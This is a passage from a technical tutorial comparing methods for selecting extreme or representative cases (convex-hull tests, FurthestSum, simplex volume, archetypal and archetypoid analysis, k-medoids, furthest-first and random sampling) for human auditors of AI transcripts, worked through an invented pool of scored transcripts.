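The method misses cases that are extreme only on three or more axes together. Suppose four transcripts score (0, 0, 0), (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10) on three kinds of failure, and a fifth scores (4, 4, 4). The fifth has the highest total, 12, so it is a vertex. But it appears at (4, 4) in all three two-axis plots, inside the triangle formed by the others. An auditor would want to see a transcript in which the model is moderately bad in three ways at once. The number of cases also depends on the data, so the auditor still has to cut the list to $K$.

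Random directions avoid some of this. Han, Osting and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic methods for approximate archetypal analysis*, rank the cases by a random weighted sum of all the axes, record which comes first, and repeat many times. They keep the cases that come first most often, stopping when these account for a set share of the draws. An auditor could instead keep the top $K$. In the invented pool, A comes first in a quarter of all directions and B and C in 37.5% each. The barely protruding transcript at (5.1, 5) would come first in only 0.3%, so this method would rank it well below the others, which the full vertex list does not do.

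Random directions find sharp corners more often than blunt ones, so they can miss a rare failure. On the three-axis version of the pool, the transcript that leaks the address comes first in just 1.5% of directions, and an auditor who tries 100 random directions has a 22% chance of missing it. Scoring the leak 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1 raises its share to 27%. Changing the units in this way can change how the vertices rank by share, but not which transcripts are vertices.

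Han and colleagues prove a limit on how far the approximate hull can fall short of the real one. At an accuracy setting of 0.01 on two axes, the shortfall is at most 4.4% of the distance from the origin to the furthest case. But on twelve axes, the same setting gives a limit of twice that distance, which any selection would satisfy. They address this by reducing the number of dimensions first, which works if the data lie close to a flat subspace but carries the same risk as PCA.

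### FurthestSum

FurthestSum works with distances and returns exactly $K$ cases. It starts from a random case and keeps adding the one with the greatest total distance to the set $S$ of cases chosen so far:

$$n^{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{n} \sum_{a \in S} \lVert x_n - a \rVert$$

Mair and Sjölund add in *Archetypal Analysis++* that users normally discard the random first case at the end and choose a replacement by the same rule.

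Suppose $K$ is 3 and the random start is a transcript at (2, 2). B and C are both 8.2 away, further than any other case, so the method picks one of them, say B. It then picks C, whose distances to (2, 2) and B add up to 22.4. Next, it drops the starting transcript and looks for the case with the largest total distance from B and C. A's total is 20 and each transcript at (2, 2) has a total of 16.5, so the final selection is A, B and C.

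Mair and Sjölund report a 2017 criticism by Suleman that FurthestSum is prone to redundant picks, mainly when $K$ is large. A redundant pick lies inside the hull of the other picks, so it doesn't extend the range. This can happen because the formula uses total distance, which can be large for a case that is very far from most of the chosen cases, even if it is right beside one of them.

Adding two transcripts to the invented pool makes this happen. One is at (9.9, 0), next to B on the line from A to B, and the other is at (5.5, 5.5), outside the triangle. FurthestSum is asked for four cases, again starting from (2, 2). Once it has chosen A, B and C, the total distance to those three is 24.1 from (9.9, 0) and 22.0 from (5.5, 5.5). It therefore takes (9.9, 0), which is nearly a copy of B, and leaves out (5.5, 5.5), which is a real corner. Furthest-first selection, which uses only the distance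 to the nearest chosen case, would take (5.5, 5.5).

People mostly use FurthestSum to choose starting positions for archetypal analysis. A redundant pick matters less there, because later fitting steps move the archetypes and it can still end up somewhere useful. Mair and Sjölund make this point about their own starting method, AA++, and it seems to apply equally to FurthestSum. Even for this use, though, they cite two studies in which random starting points gave better results than FurthestSum, and suggest that its early choice of poor boundary points may trap the fitting in a bad solution.

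If an auditor reads the FurthestSum picks without refining them first, no later step will correct a bad pick. The simplest precaution is to run the linear program on the picks alone. If one of twelve picks is a mixture of the other eleven, the auditor can replace it. This test catches exact redundancy but misses a near-copy that lies slightly outside the hull of the others, so the distances between the picks are worth checking too.

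### Simplex volume maximisation

A simplex is the simplest solid with a given number of corners: a line segment for two, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four. Simplex volume maximisation, as Alcacer and colleagues describe it, adds real cases one at a time so that the shape they span is as large as possible. For $K$ cases, the volume is

$$V = \frac{1}{(K-1)!}\sqrt{\det(E^\top E)}, \qquad E = [\,x_2 - x_1, \; \dots, \; x_K - x_1\,]$$

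For A, B and C, the columns of $E$ are (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the square root is 100 and the area is 50. Three transcripts from the large groups at (2, 2), (6, 2) and (2, 6) span a triangle with an area of only 8. A step-by-step search finds the larger triangle by starting with the two transcripts that are furthest apart, B and C, at a distance of 14.1. It then adds the transcript furthest from the line through them, which is A, at a distance of 7.1. Half the product of the two distances is again 50.

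Selecting cases by volume avoids near-copies better than selecting them by total distance. A transcript right next to B adds almost no height to a shape that already has B as a corner, so it is unlikely to be selected. With three cases on two axes, the choice of units doesn't affect the selection either, because stretching one axis multiplies every triangle's area by the same factor. Units have no effect only when $K$ is exactly one more than the number of axes.

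The method can also choose at most one more case than there are axes. Any four points on a flat page span a tetrahedron of zero volume, so with two axes the formula can't rank a fourth case, and an auditor with five axes can't use it to choose twelve transcripts. Choosing one case at a time can also miss the largest triangle, because the two cases furthest apart need not be among its corners. A case with one badly wrong score can be selected immediately, as it can with FurthestSum.

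Volume does not depend on where most of the pool lies. Alcacer and colleagues present a large volume as the way to reduce the total error of the mixtures, but the two aims can conflict when $K$ is small. If the auditor asks for two transcripts from the invented pool, volume maximisation returns B and C, with an RSS of 2,410. The pair with the lowest RSS, at (6, 2) and (2, 6), has an RSS of only 912, largely because it is closer to the 100 transcripts at (2, 2). An auditor looking for rare behaviour may well prefer B and C, but they summarise the other 321 transcripts poorly.

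## Fitting a fixed number of extremes: archetypes and archetypoids

Hull tests and their quick approximations select cases only by how far out they lie. Archetypal analysis, and the archetypoid version that uses only real cases, also depend on how well the K chosen extremes account for the rest of the pool. Both methods count every case in the residual sum of squares (RSS), so a group of 100 similar transcripts has far more influence than a single strange one.

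### The model in matrix form

Put the behaviour vectors into a table X, with one row for each case and one column for each axis. For the invented pool, X has 323 rows and two columns. Archetypal analysis approximates this table by

$$X \approx SCX, \qquad s_{nk} \ge 0,\ \sum_k s_{nk} = 1, \qquad c_{kn} \ge 0,\ \sum_n c_{kn} = 1$$

In the product SCX, the matrix C has one row for each archetype and one column for each case. Each row holds the shares in which real cases combine to make that archetype, so CX lists the K archetypes, one per row. The matrix S has one row for each case and one column for each archetype, and each row holds the mixture weights that rebuild that case from the archetypes.

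In this notation, the RSS that the fit minimises is

$$\mathrm{RSS} = \lVert X - SCX \rVert_F^2$$

or the sum of the squares of every entry in the table of errors. The conditions on C keep each archetype inside the convex hull, and those on S make the mixture weights readable as shares. Alcacer and colleagues point out that several other methods fit the same equation with different conditions. If every row of S has to be a single 1 and otherwise zeros, for example, each case belongs wholly to one representative, and the model becomes k-means.

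### Fitting S and C in turns

Nobody has a formula that gives S and C directly, so the standard algorithm alternates between them:

1. Choose K starting archetypes, usually real cases.
2. Hold the archetypes still. For each case, find the mixture weights that bring it closest to a mixture of them.
3. Hold the weights still. For each archetype in turn, subtract what the other archetypes contribute to every case, then find the blend of real cases that best explains what remains.
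4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the RSS stops falling.

For archetype $k$, step 3 solves

$$\min_{c_k} \big\lVert \tilde X - s_k c_k X \big\rVert_F^2, \qquad \tilde X = X - \sum_{k' \ne k} s_{k'} c_{k'} X$$

where $s_k$ is column $k$ of S and $c_k$ is row $k$ of C.

Suppose the auditor asks for two archetypes from the invented pool and starts from one transcript at (6, 2) and one at (2, 6), with an RSS of 912. In step 2, each transcript at (2, 2) gets half of each archetype, because the nearest point on the line between them is (4, 4). B gets 100% of the archetype at (6, 2). In step 3, the 100 transcripts at (2, 2) pull the archetypes inwards to about (5.18, 1.13) and (1.32, 5.38). Recomputing the mixture weights then lowers the RSS to 611. The lowest possible RSS with two archetypes is 582, when they are at about (6.65, 0) and (0, 6.65).

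Each step is a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best possible for that step. The problem as a whole isn't convex, because S and C multiply each other. Swapping the labels "archetype 1" and "archetype 2" in the two-archetype solution gives a second solution with the same RSS of 582. If the whole problem were convex, the average of these two solutions would have an RSS of at most 582. But averaging them puts both archetypes at (3.3, 3.3), with an RSS of 2,271.

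The RSS never rises from one step to the next and can't go below zero, so the algorithm always settles. *Subarchetypal Analysis* (Bolós, Mollar-Gumbau and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it may settle in a local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve, though a different starting point might lead to a better one. The usual precaution is to run the fit from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest RSS.

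### Where the archetypes lie

Cutler and Breiman proved that where the archetypes lie depends on how K compares with the number of cases on the boundary of the hull.

- If K is 1, the best archetype is the mean of the pool.
- If K is more than 1 but less than the number of boundary cases, some best-fitting set of archetypes lies entirely on the boundary.
- If K equals the number of boundary cases, choosing those cases gives an RSS of zero.

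When K is 1, the method therefore returns the least extreme profile possible. The result for intermediate K can be shown by taking two archetypes and sliding one directly away from the other until it reaches the boundary. The new set of mixtures contains all the old ones, so no case can end up further from the set.

However, a point on the boundary need not be a vertex. The archetype at (6.65, 0) lies on the edge between A and B and is about one-third A and two-thirds B. The last part of the theorem also uses more archetypes than necessary, because the vertices alone already bring the RSS to zero. Alcacer and colleagues note that once K exceeds the number of vertices, the extra archetypes can be anywhere inside the hull without affecting the fit.

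### Why an auditor wants archetypoids

No transcript in the pool scores (6.65, 0), so an auditor who gets that archetype has nothing to read.

Archetypoid analysis, which Vinué, Epifanio and Alemany introduced in 2015, removes the problem by changing one condition. Every entry of C has to be 0 or 1:

$$c_{kn} \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad \sum_n c_{kn} = 1$$

Each row of C then contains exactly one 1, so it selects one real case. The mixture weights in S have the same constraints as before and can still be fractions. The auditor gets K transcripts to read and a description of every other transcript as a mixture of those K.

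*Functional archetype and archetypoid analysis* (Epifanio, 2016) shows how much easier real cases are to discuss. Epifanio took average monthly temperatures from 35 Canadian weather stations and set the number of archetypoids to four because Canada has four climate zones. The analysis selected Montreal, Resolute, Dawson and Victoria, one from each zone. The four archetypes were temperature curves close to those of these stations, but only the archetypoids are places a reader can find on a map.

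Restricting C can't lower the best possible RSS and usually raises it, which means a worse fit. It also makes the computation harder, because the algorithm can no longer adjust the archetypes gradually and must choose among separate cases. There are about 5 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 12 transcripts out of 5,000, far too many to try.

### BUILD and SWAP

The standard algorithm for archetypoids uses two phases taken from a k-medoids clustering method. BUILD chooses a starting set of K real cases, and SWAP improves it by exchanging one case at a time.

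BUILD begins with an ordinary archetypal analysis and replaces each archetype with a real case. Epifanio describes three ways of doing this, each of which gives a different starting set:

- the case nearest to the archetype;
- the case with the largest mixture weight on the archetype, meaning the case that the archetype describes most fully;
- the case with the largest share in the blend that makes up the archetype.

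On the invented pool with K at 2, these rules give different starting cases. The transcripts nearest to (6.65, 0) are at (6, 2), so the nearest-case rule starts from one transcript at (6, 2) and one at (2, 6). The other two rules start from B and C, because B has a mixture weight of 100% on the first archetype and makes up two-thirds of that archetype's blend.

SWAP then tries replacing each chosen case with each unchosen one. For each trial, it refits the mixture weights of the whole pool and computes the RSS. It makes the exchange that lowers the RSS most, and repeats this until no single exchange lowers it further. With B and C as the starting pair, the RSS is 2,410. The best first exchange replaces B with a transcript at (6, 2), which lowers the RSS to 1,209. (Replacing C with one at (2, 6) would do equally well.) Replacing C with a transcript at (2, 6) then lowers it to 912. No further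 exchange lowers it, so all three starting rules lead to the same pair.

They also led to the same four weather stations in Epifanio's example. Agreement between starts is reassuring but doesn't prove that the result is the best, because an improvement might require changing two cases at once. In the invented pool, an auditor can check all 52,003 pairs and confirm that 912 is the minimum.

To choose K cases out of N, SWAP tries K(N − K) exchanges per round, and each exchange requires a new set of mixture weights for every case. For two transcripts out of 323, a round has 642 exchanges. For 12 out of 5,000, it has 59,856 exchanges and about 300 million small fits. Because of this computation, Alcacer and colleagues advise using the algorithm only when the representatives have to be real observations. One reason they give is that experts need to inspect real cases, as an auditor does.

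### One, two and three cases from the pool

The full results for the invented pool show how much the answer depends on K.

| K | Best archetypes | RSS | Best archetypoids | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.3, 3.3) | 2,271 | one transcript at (3, 3) | 2,334 |
| 2 | (6.65, 0) and (0, 6.65) | 582 | one transcript at (6, 2) and one at (2, 6) | 912 |
| 3 | A, B and C | 0 | A, B and C | 0 |

If the auditor reads only one case, it will be an average transcript. Epifanio describes the single archetypoid as the medoid of the pool, which is correct if the medoid minimises squared distances. If it minimises unsquared distances, the two can differ, although here both are at (3, 3).

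With two cases, the auditor sees neither B nor C. Both selected transcripts are inside the hull, though by the theorem archetypes never have to be. Moving them outwards along the line through them, to (8, 0) and (0, 8), would cut the RSS from 912 to 880, but the pool has no transcripts there. Epifanio gives a smaller example that amounts to four cases at (0, 0), (1, 0.8), (0.8, 1) and (0.9, 0.9). The best pair is (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9), even though (0.9, 0.9) is halfway between the other two cases.

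The selection therefore favours common behaviour whenever K is too small to cover the corners. In the two-case solution, B adds 20 to the RSS, while the transcripts at (2, 2) together add 800. B and C would become the best pair only if the pool held at least 62 transcripts at each. With a small K, archetypoid analysis sometimes selects cases that are not extreme, so an auditor should run the vertex test on the selected cases before calling them extreme.

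The sets aren't nested either. No transcript appears in more than one row of the table, so an auditor who has read the best set of two and has time for one more would have to read three new transcripts to cover the best set of three. It is therefore better to choose K before reading any transcripts.

Merging identical vectors also changes the result unless the fit counts each distinct vector as many times as it occurs. Fitting the seven distinct vectors is much faster, but without those counts, the best pair becomes either (6, 2) with C or B with (2, 6), which are equally good. Deliberately dropping the counts can be sensible for an auditor who cares more about range than frequency.

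### Reading the mixture weights

With A, B and C selected, a transcript at (6, 2) has weights of 20% on A, 60% on B and 20% on C. Like any mixture, these weights describe only the transcript's scores. They don't mean that the model refused in 60% of its sentences or has a 60% chance of refusing next time. An auditor who finds something troubling in B can sort the other transcripts by their weight on B and read the highest first.

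Weights always sum to one, even when the fit is poor. In the two-case solution, the transcripts at (2, 2), the ones at (3, 3) and transcript A all have a weight of 50% on each case. Their mixture is (4, 4), which is 1.4 away from the transcripts at (3, 3) and 5.7 away from A. These 121 transcripts have identical weights, although A is a corner of the hull. B scores 10 for refusal, but has a weight of 100% on a transcript that scores 6. Printing each transcript's distance from its mixture next to its weights would show both problems.

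When K exceeds the number of axes by more than one, the weights also stop being unique. Suppose the pool had a fourth corner at (10, 10) and the auditor selected all four. A transcript at (5, 5) would then be half B and half C, or half A and half the new corner. The first description makes it a mixture of refusing and agreeing, and the second puts it halfway between the best and the worst transcripts in the pool. Alcacer and colleagues say that the choice often depends on the optimiser, and that anyone who needs consistent weights has to add a rule for choosing among the possible solutions. Auditors with twelve named axes and twelve selected cases don't have this problem.

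### Choosing where to start

Since the alternating algorithm can get stuck, the starting points matter. AA++ is a method that Mair and Sjölund designed for choosing them. It draws the first case at random from the pool. It then draws each further case with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the convex hull of the cases already drawn:

$$P(n) \propto \min_{q \in \mathrm{conv}(Z)} \lVert x_n - q \rVert^2$$

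Here $Z$ is the set of cases drawn so far. A case inside their hull has zero probability of being drawn, so every new draw lowers the RSS. Mair and Sjölund prove that, on average, each draw lowers it at least as much as a uniformly random draw would.

In reported tests on 15 real data sets with two kinds of pre-processing, AA++ almost always beat all the other starting methods, including FurthestSum. FurthestSum did slightly better on a small artificial example in two dimensions. The comparison measures how well the mixtures fit the data, so it gives no direct evidence about which rare cases the fit would find.

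The invented pool gives a reason for some caution on that point. If the first draw is a transcript at (2, 2), the next has a 95% chance of coming from the groups at (6, 2) and (2, 6), and only a 2% chance of being B. AA++ favours distant cases, but 100 moderately distant ones are together much more likely to supply the next draw than B is.

AA++ is also slow, because it solves a small optimisation problem for every case at almost every draw. One shortcut uses the distance to the nearest case already drawn instead of the distance to the hull, which turns the method into k-means++, a standard way to choose starting points for clustering. Another compares only a short chain of randomly chosen candidates at each draw.

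yaap's *Choosing an Initialization Method for Archetypal Analysis*, the guide to a package for the R language, suggests three runs with AA++, five with FurthestSum or k-means++, or twenty with purely random starts. More runs with FurthestSum may add little, because it often returns the same boundary cases every time. In the guide's example, 250 points near the corners of a triangle, most starting methods led to essentially the same fit. The choice matters more when the data have a less obvious shape.

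### Large pools and software

For ordinary archetypes, an auditor with a large pool can use gradient methods, which adjust S and C in small steps. The work per step grows in proportion to the number of cases, but these methods need many more steps. The auditor can also fit the model to a coreset, a weighted sample that stands in for the full pool. For archetypal analysis, the usual way to build one is to draw cases with probability proportional to their squared distance from the mean.

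A coreset's guarantee covers the total error, but not individual cases. In the invented pool, B is eight times as likely to come up in a coreset draw as in a uniform one. Even so, a coreset of 50 draws would miss B 29% of the time. Keeping all the boundary cases is safer, but it saves work only if the pool has few axes.

The framework that Bolós and colleagues propose lets the user name subsets of the data and choose representatives only from those subsets, while still counting every case in the RSS. They aim to build in expert knowledge, but an auditor could also name a single subset containing only the hull vertices. In the invented pool, the best pair would then be B and C, with a higher RSS, and SWAP would search three candidates instead of 323.

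Subsets can also ensure that each part of an audit is represented. In AISI's exercise with seven models, an auditor could require at least one run from each. If the auditor wants twelve runs and lets the other five come from any model, there are 462 ways to divide the twelve among the models, and each needs its own fit. If the auditor fixes the number of runs from each model, only one fit is needed.

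Alcacer and colleagues list more than a dozen free packages, but only a few of them can pick out real cases. In R, adamethods can do this and includes a version for large data. Bolós and colleagues provide the R package subarchetypes for the constrained version of the method. In Python, the archetypes package handles both archetypes and archetypoids and draws the standard plots. The popular py_pcha is fast but returns only computed archetypes.

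Packages also differ in whether they rescale the data. The R package archetypes (not the Python package of the same name) standardises every column by default, as Epifanio notes, while yaap leaves the values unchanged. Scaling can change which cases are selected, so an audit report should record the package and its scaling setting.

### Kernel and deep versions

Straight-line mixtures can be a poor description of curved data. Kernel archetypal analysis can work from similarities alone because the RSS depends on X only through the table of products $XX^\top$:

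$$\mathrm{RSS} = \mathrm{tr}(G) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(SCG) + \mathrm{tr}(SCGC^\top S^\top), \qquad G = XX^\top$$

Here tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. The user can replace $G$ with any valid table of similarities without changing the fitting steps. For instance, an auditor could compare agent runs by the sequence of tools they used, without first turning each run into a list of scores.

Restricting the method to real cases gives the auditor something to read, but it remains harder to say what makes a case extreme. With the widely used Gaussian similarity, every case has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, so all the cases lie on a sphere, where every distinct point is a corner. "Extreme" then means roughly "unlike the other groups of cases", and no particular score explains why a case is extreme. Memory also limits the method, because a full table of similarities for 100,000 cases has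 ten billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes at standard precision.

Deep archetypal analysis trains a neural network to find the space and the extremes together. Keller and colleagues explain that a learned space has no absolute frame of reference, so they fix the archetypes in advance at the corners of a simplex and train the network to arrange the data around them. A flexible enough network can put almost any case at a corner. Alcacer and colleagues conclude that which cases become archetypes depends on the learned transformation as much as on the data.

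Side information, extra labels that the network also has to predict, narrows the possibilities. Keller and colleagues trained their model on the same set of small organic molecules with different side information, and the archetypes for heat capacity differed from those for band gap energy, an electronic property. They see this as an advantage because the user can choose which kind of extreme matters. An auditor might supply harm ratings as side information, but the selection would then partly reflect those ratings. A second auditor with different ratings, or perhaps just another training run, could get different cases from the same transcripts.

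A simpler option is to compute embeddings with a fixed network and run the ordinary linear method on them. Directions in the embedding space are still hard to name, but the space doesn't change during the fit, and anyone with the same network can repeat the selection.

### Archetypes of a language model's answers

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied archetypal analysis directly to language-model outputs in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, but for a different purpose. They wanted to identify answers that are likely to be hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They expected a model that doesn't know the answer to give varied answers when asked repeatedly.

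For each question in the factual tests, they took one default answer and then sampled 20 more at a setting that makes the model's choices more random. They turned the 20 answers into embeddings, reduced these to 15 dimensions with PCA, and fitted 16 archetypes. They then computed the volume $V$ of the archetypes' convex hull and used its logarithm, divided by the number of dimensions $d$, as the score:

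$$H_G = \frac{1}{d} \log (V + \epsilon)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents errors when the volume is zero. The theoretical argument is that if answers are confined to a region, their entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) can't exceed the logarithm of the region's volume. This holds only to the extent that the archetypes enclose the range of answers the model might give.

Phillips and colleagues tested four models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five question sets. One set tested for ambiguous questions, and the others covered trivia, science and medicine. They measured success by AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50. The volume score's AUROC ranged from 54.9 to 82.1, and it was the best of four methods in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.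 On trivia with GPT-4o mini it reached 76.7, against 75.3 for the next-best method. On science questions with the same model, asking the model whether its answer was true reached 77.6, against 68.8 for the volume score.

The archetypes seem to matter little for this score. On trivia, the AUROC was 75.3 whether there were 4, 8, 12 or 16 archetypes. Reducing the number of dimensions from 15 to 2 lowered it to 69.2, and sampling only 5 answers lowered it to 70.5. Sixteen archetypes also barely summarise 20 answers, since an auditor who read one real answer for each archetype would save at most four readings.

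A second score ranks the individual answers by combining each answer's distance from its nearest neighbours, its distance from the average, and its reliance on archetypes that the other answers rarely use. Phillips and colleagues then replaced the default answer with the least suspicious of the 20, but only for questions where the sample contained both true and false answers. The effect on the hallucination rate ranged from a rise of 0.5 percentage points to a fall of 31.3. The biggest fall was for GPT-3.5 Turbo on real patients' questions, where a simpler method based on comparing pairs of answers reduced the rate by 32.2 points.

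The study uses archetypes to find the least extreme of 20 answers to one question, and nobody has to read the archetypes themselves. An auditor works with cases from many questions and needs to read the extreme ones. The study's good results are therefore little evidence about whether archetypoids would lead an auditor to important failures.

One finding does carry over. When fewer than half of the sampled answers were false, the false ones tended to be the outliers. When more than three-quarters were false, the true ones tended to be the outliers instead. Extreme cases are those unlike the rest of the pool, so if a model fails most of the time, its extreme cases may be the ones where it behaved well. Volume can also miss repeated errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has almost no spread. An auditor could still record each question's spread as another axis, alongside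 a judge's accuracy score. Questions with low spread and low accuracy would then form their own corner.

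## Extreme cases compared with clusters and random samples

Archetypoid analysis and k-medoids clustering both select K real cases from a pool, and both try to minimize a sum of errors. They can still select entirely different cases from the same data, because they use the selected cases differently to describe the rest of the pool.

### Four methods in one equation

Alcacer and colleagues write both methods in the form X ≈ SCX, along with archetypal analysis and k-means. Depending on the method, a row of C or S holds either shares that sum to one or a single 1 and otherwise zeros, which gives four combinations:

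| Method | What a representative is (row of C) | How it describes a case (row of S) |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypal analysis | a blend of real cases | as a mixture of the representatives |
| Archetypoid analysis | one real case | as a mixture of the representatives |
| k-means | a blend of real cases | by one representative |
| k-medoids | one real case | by one representative |

K-means starts with K centres and assigns every case to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats both steps until no case changes centre. It uses the average because that point has the smallest total squared distance to the group, although the condition on C would allow any blend as a centre. K-medoids requires each centre to be a real case, so an auditor can read it.

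Requiring single 1s in S, as in C, can't lower the best possible squared error. With three representatives for the invented pool, the lowest error is 0 for archetypal and archetypoid analysis, 82 for k-means and 88 for k-medoids. The clustering methods have larger errors partly because they describe each transcript with one label, while the archetypal methods use three weights, so these figures don't show which method is better for an auditor.

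### Distance to a case or to a mixture

The condition on S decides what counts as an error. Clustering measures the distance from each case to the nearest representative:

$$\sum_{n} \min_{k} \lVert x_n - a_k \rVert^2$$

Archetypal methods measure the distance to the nearest point in the hull of all the representatives:

$$\sum_{n} \; \min_{q \,\in\, \mathrm{conv}(a_1, \dots, a_K)} \lVert x_n - q \rVert^2$$

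The hull contains the representatives and everything between them, so for any given set of representatives the second sum is never larger than the first. A representative at a corner helps to describe all the cases between it and the other corners, so archetypal methods tend to push representatives outwards. In clustering, a representative only helps to describe the cases close to it, so the best places for representatives are where many cases lie.

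With K at 3, k-medoids selects one transcript from each large group of the invented pool, at (2, 2), (6, 2) and (2, 6). The total squared error is 88, with 40 from the 20 transcripts at (3, 3), 8 from A, and 20 each from B and C. K-medoids software often minimises plain distances instead of squared ones, but the selection here is the same. Archetypoid analysis again selects A, B and C.

With K = 4, k-medoids adds a transcript at (3, 3), which lowers the error to 48. The 20 transcripts there were each only 1.4 away from their representative, while B is 4.5 away from its own, but together the 20 added more to the error than B does. K-medoids would take B or C as its fifth case, the other as its sixth and A as its seventh, at which point it would have selected every distinct behaviour vector in the pool. Adding (3, 3) or any other case to archetypoid analysis would not lower its error, which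 is already zero.

Clustering can pick out a rare transcript if it is far enough from everything else. Suppose the pool also had one transcript at (10, 10). Its squared distance to the nearest of the three medoids would be 80, twice what the whole group at (3, 3) contributes, so k-medoids would take it as the fourth case. B doesn't get its own cluster because it is too close to the 100 transcripts at (6, 2), which show a fairly strong tendency to refuse, and the method treats it as a somewhat unusual member of that group. Missing cases like B is a weakness for an auditor, since the most serious failures may well be stronger versions of common ones.

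### Furthest-first selection

Furthest-first selection has a third aim, which is that no case in the pool should be far from the nearest selected one. The auditor starts with one case and keeps adding the case whose distance to its nearest selected case is largest. The quantity to keep small is a maximum instead of a sum, a problem that computer scientists call k-centre:

$$\max_{n} \min_{k} \lVert x_n - a_k \rVert$$

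*Scout* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to choose sample documents from a large collection. An AI agent studies the sample to learn where in a document the answer to a question usually is, so the sample has to include every common layout. Selection starts with the document furthest from the collection's average and stops when the next document's distance from the sample is less than half the previous one's.

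Under these rules, with ordinary distances, the first pick from the invented pool is B or C, which are equally far from the average. If it is B, the next pick is C, which is 14.1 away, followed by A, which is 10 away from both. The largest remaining distance is then 4.5, from B to the transcripts at (6, 2) and from C to those at (2, 6). This is less than half of 10, so the selection stops at A, B and C.

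The greedy procedure may not give the smallest possible maximum distance, but its maximum is at most twice the smallest. If its maximum is $g$, the K selected cases and the case at distance $g$ from the nearest of them make K + 1 cases, any two of which are at least $g$ apart. With any other choice of K representatives, at least two of these K + 1 cases share a nearest representative. One of those two must be at least $g/2$ away from it, since otherwise the two would be less than $g$ apart. In the invented pool, the smallest possible maximum is 4, and the procedure gave 4.5. This proof requires a distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The cosine distance that Lin and colleagues use lacks this property, so they prove a different guarantee.

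Their theorem guarantees that the sample includes at least one document from every cluster whose distance to all other documents exceeds the final $g$. This condition excludes many clusters. For example, the 100 transcripts at (6, 2) are only 3.2 from the group at (3, 3), so the theorem doesn't cover them, and A, B and C include none of them. An auditor can treat the theorem as a guarantee about isolated groups, however small.

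Lin and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence on whether furthest-first selection beats random sampling. In the version without furthest-first selection, an AI agent took over the sampling as well as writing and choosing the search rules. Accuracy on court opinions was 0.81 for that version and 0.93 for the full system, but any of the three changes could account for the difference.

Furthest-first selection has a practical advantage over archetypoids because its lists are nested, so an auditor with time for one more transcript can add it without replacing the others. It can also select isolated transcripts inside the hull. Suppose the pool contained a single transcript at (5, 5), in which the model partly refuses and partly agrees. Its scores are the average of B's and C's, so archetypoid analysis can reconstruct it from them without selecting it. But it is 7.1 from each of A, B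 and C, so furthest-first selection would take it fourth. That transcript is worth reading if mixed behaviour might be worse than either kind alone.

A maximum can depend on one case, so the method, like FurthestSum, can pick a scoring error early. It also ignores how common each kind of case is, so a reader of the list can't tell whether a selected case represents 100 others or only itself.

### Three selections from the invented pool

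Scoring three selections by all three criteria makes the trade-offs visible. The third selection in the table has the smallest possible maximum distance.

| Selected transcripts | Total squared distance to nearest case | Total squared distance to nearest mixture | Largest distance to nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each at (2, 2), (6, 2) and (2, 6) | **88** | 48 | 4.5 |
| A, B and C | 5,160 | **0** | 4.5 |
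| One at (2, 2), with B and C | 3,248 | 8 | **4.0** |

Each selection is best by one criterion. The 5,160 for A, B and C shows the drawback of reading only extremes, since the reader sees none of the 320 other transcripts, most of which are well away from any corner. The first two selections tie in the last column because the medoids are far from B and C, while the corners are far from the large groups.

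The third selection may suit many auditors better than the other two. It includes the two serious failures and one ordinary transcript, and only A lies outside the triangle they form. Leaving out A adds 8 to the mixture error, but the model did nothing wrong in that transcript.

The number of cases matters as much as the method. When K is 2, archetypoid analysis and clustering both miss B and C. Furthest-first selection selects both when it starts from the case furthest from the average.

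### What random draws add

Three random draws from the pool rarely find a serious failure. The chance that they include B or C is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{321}{3}}{\binom{323}{3}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9%. An auditor would need 95 draws to have an even chance of reading either one, and 251 of the 323 to raise the chance to 95%. The chance that three draws are exactly A, B and C is one in 5.6 million.

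Random draws don't summarise the common behaviour especially well either. Three draws include one transcript from each large group only 18% of the time, while k-medoids does so every time. K-medoids also gives group sizes, with 121 transcripts nearest to the medoid at (2, 2) and 101 nearest to each of the others.

The auditor doesn't need a sample to find out how common a measured behaviour is. Every transcript already has a refusal score, so the auditor can count those that score 6 or more, which are 101 of the 323. A random sample is useful for learning what the scores get wrong or leave out. Because the sample doesn't depend on the axes, the auditor can use it to check the judge's scores and estimate how often the judge is mistaken. The sample can also include behaviours that nobody thought to measure. If a behaviour occurs in a tenth of a large pool, thirty random transcripts have about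 a 96% chance of including at least one example.

Three random draws find the transcript that leaks a home address 0.9% of the time. K-medoids finds it 1% of the time if it picks at random among the 100 transcripts at (2, 2), and archetypoid analysis with K at 3 never finds it. If an unmeasured behaviour were common but always occurred in the middle of the hull, random sampling would have a good chance of finding it, while a search for corners would always miss it.

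### Studies that select items to rank models

Most experiments on selecting a few items from many have aimed to rank models with less evaluation. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, studied which texts human evaluators should score when they can't score them all. Their main test used nine language pairs from the 2023 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. They selected 5% to 50% of the texts and checked how closely the resulting ranking of systems matched the ranking on the full set. The baseline was random selection, repeated 100 times.

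One of their selectors took the texts with the lowest automatic quality scores, and another took those whose scores varied most between systems. Both were only slightly better than random selection. The best selector took the texts that the systems had translated most differently. Overall, the methods matched the ranking accuracy of random selection with about 70% as many human annotations.

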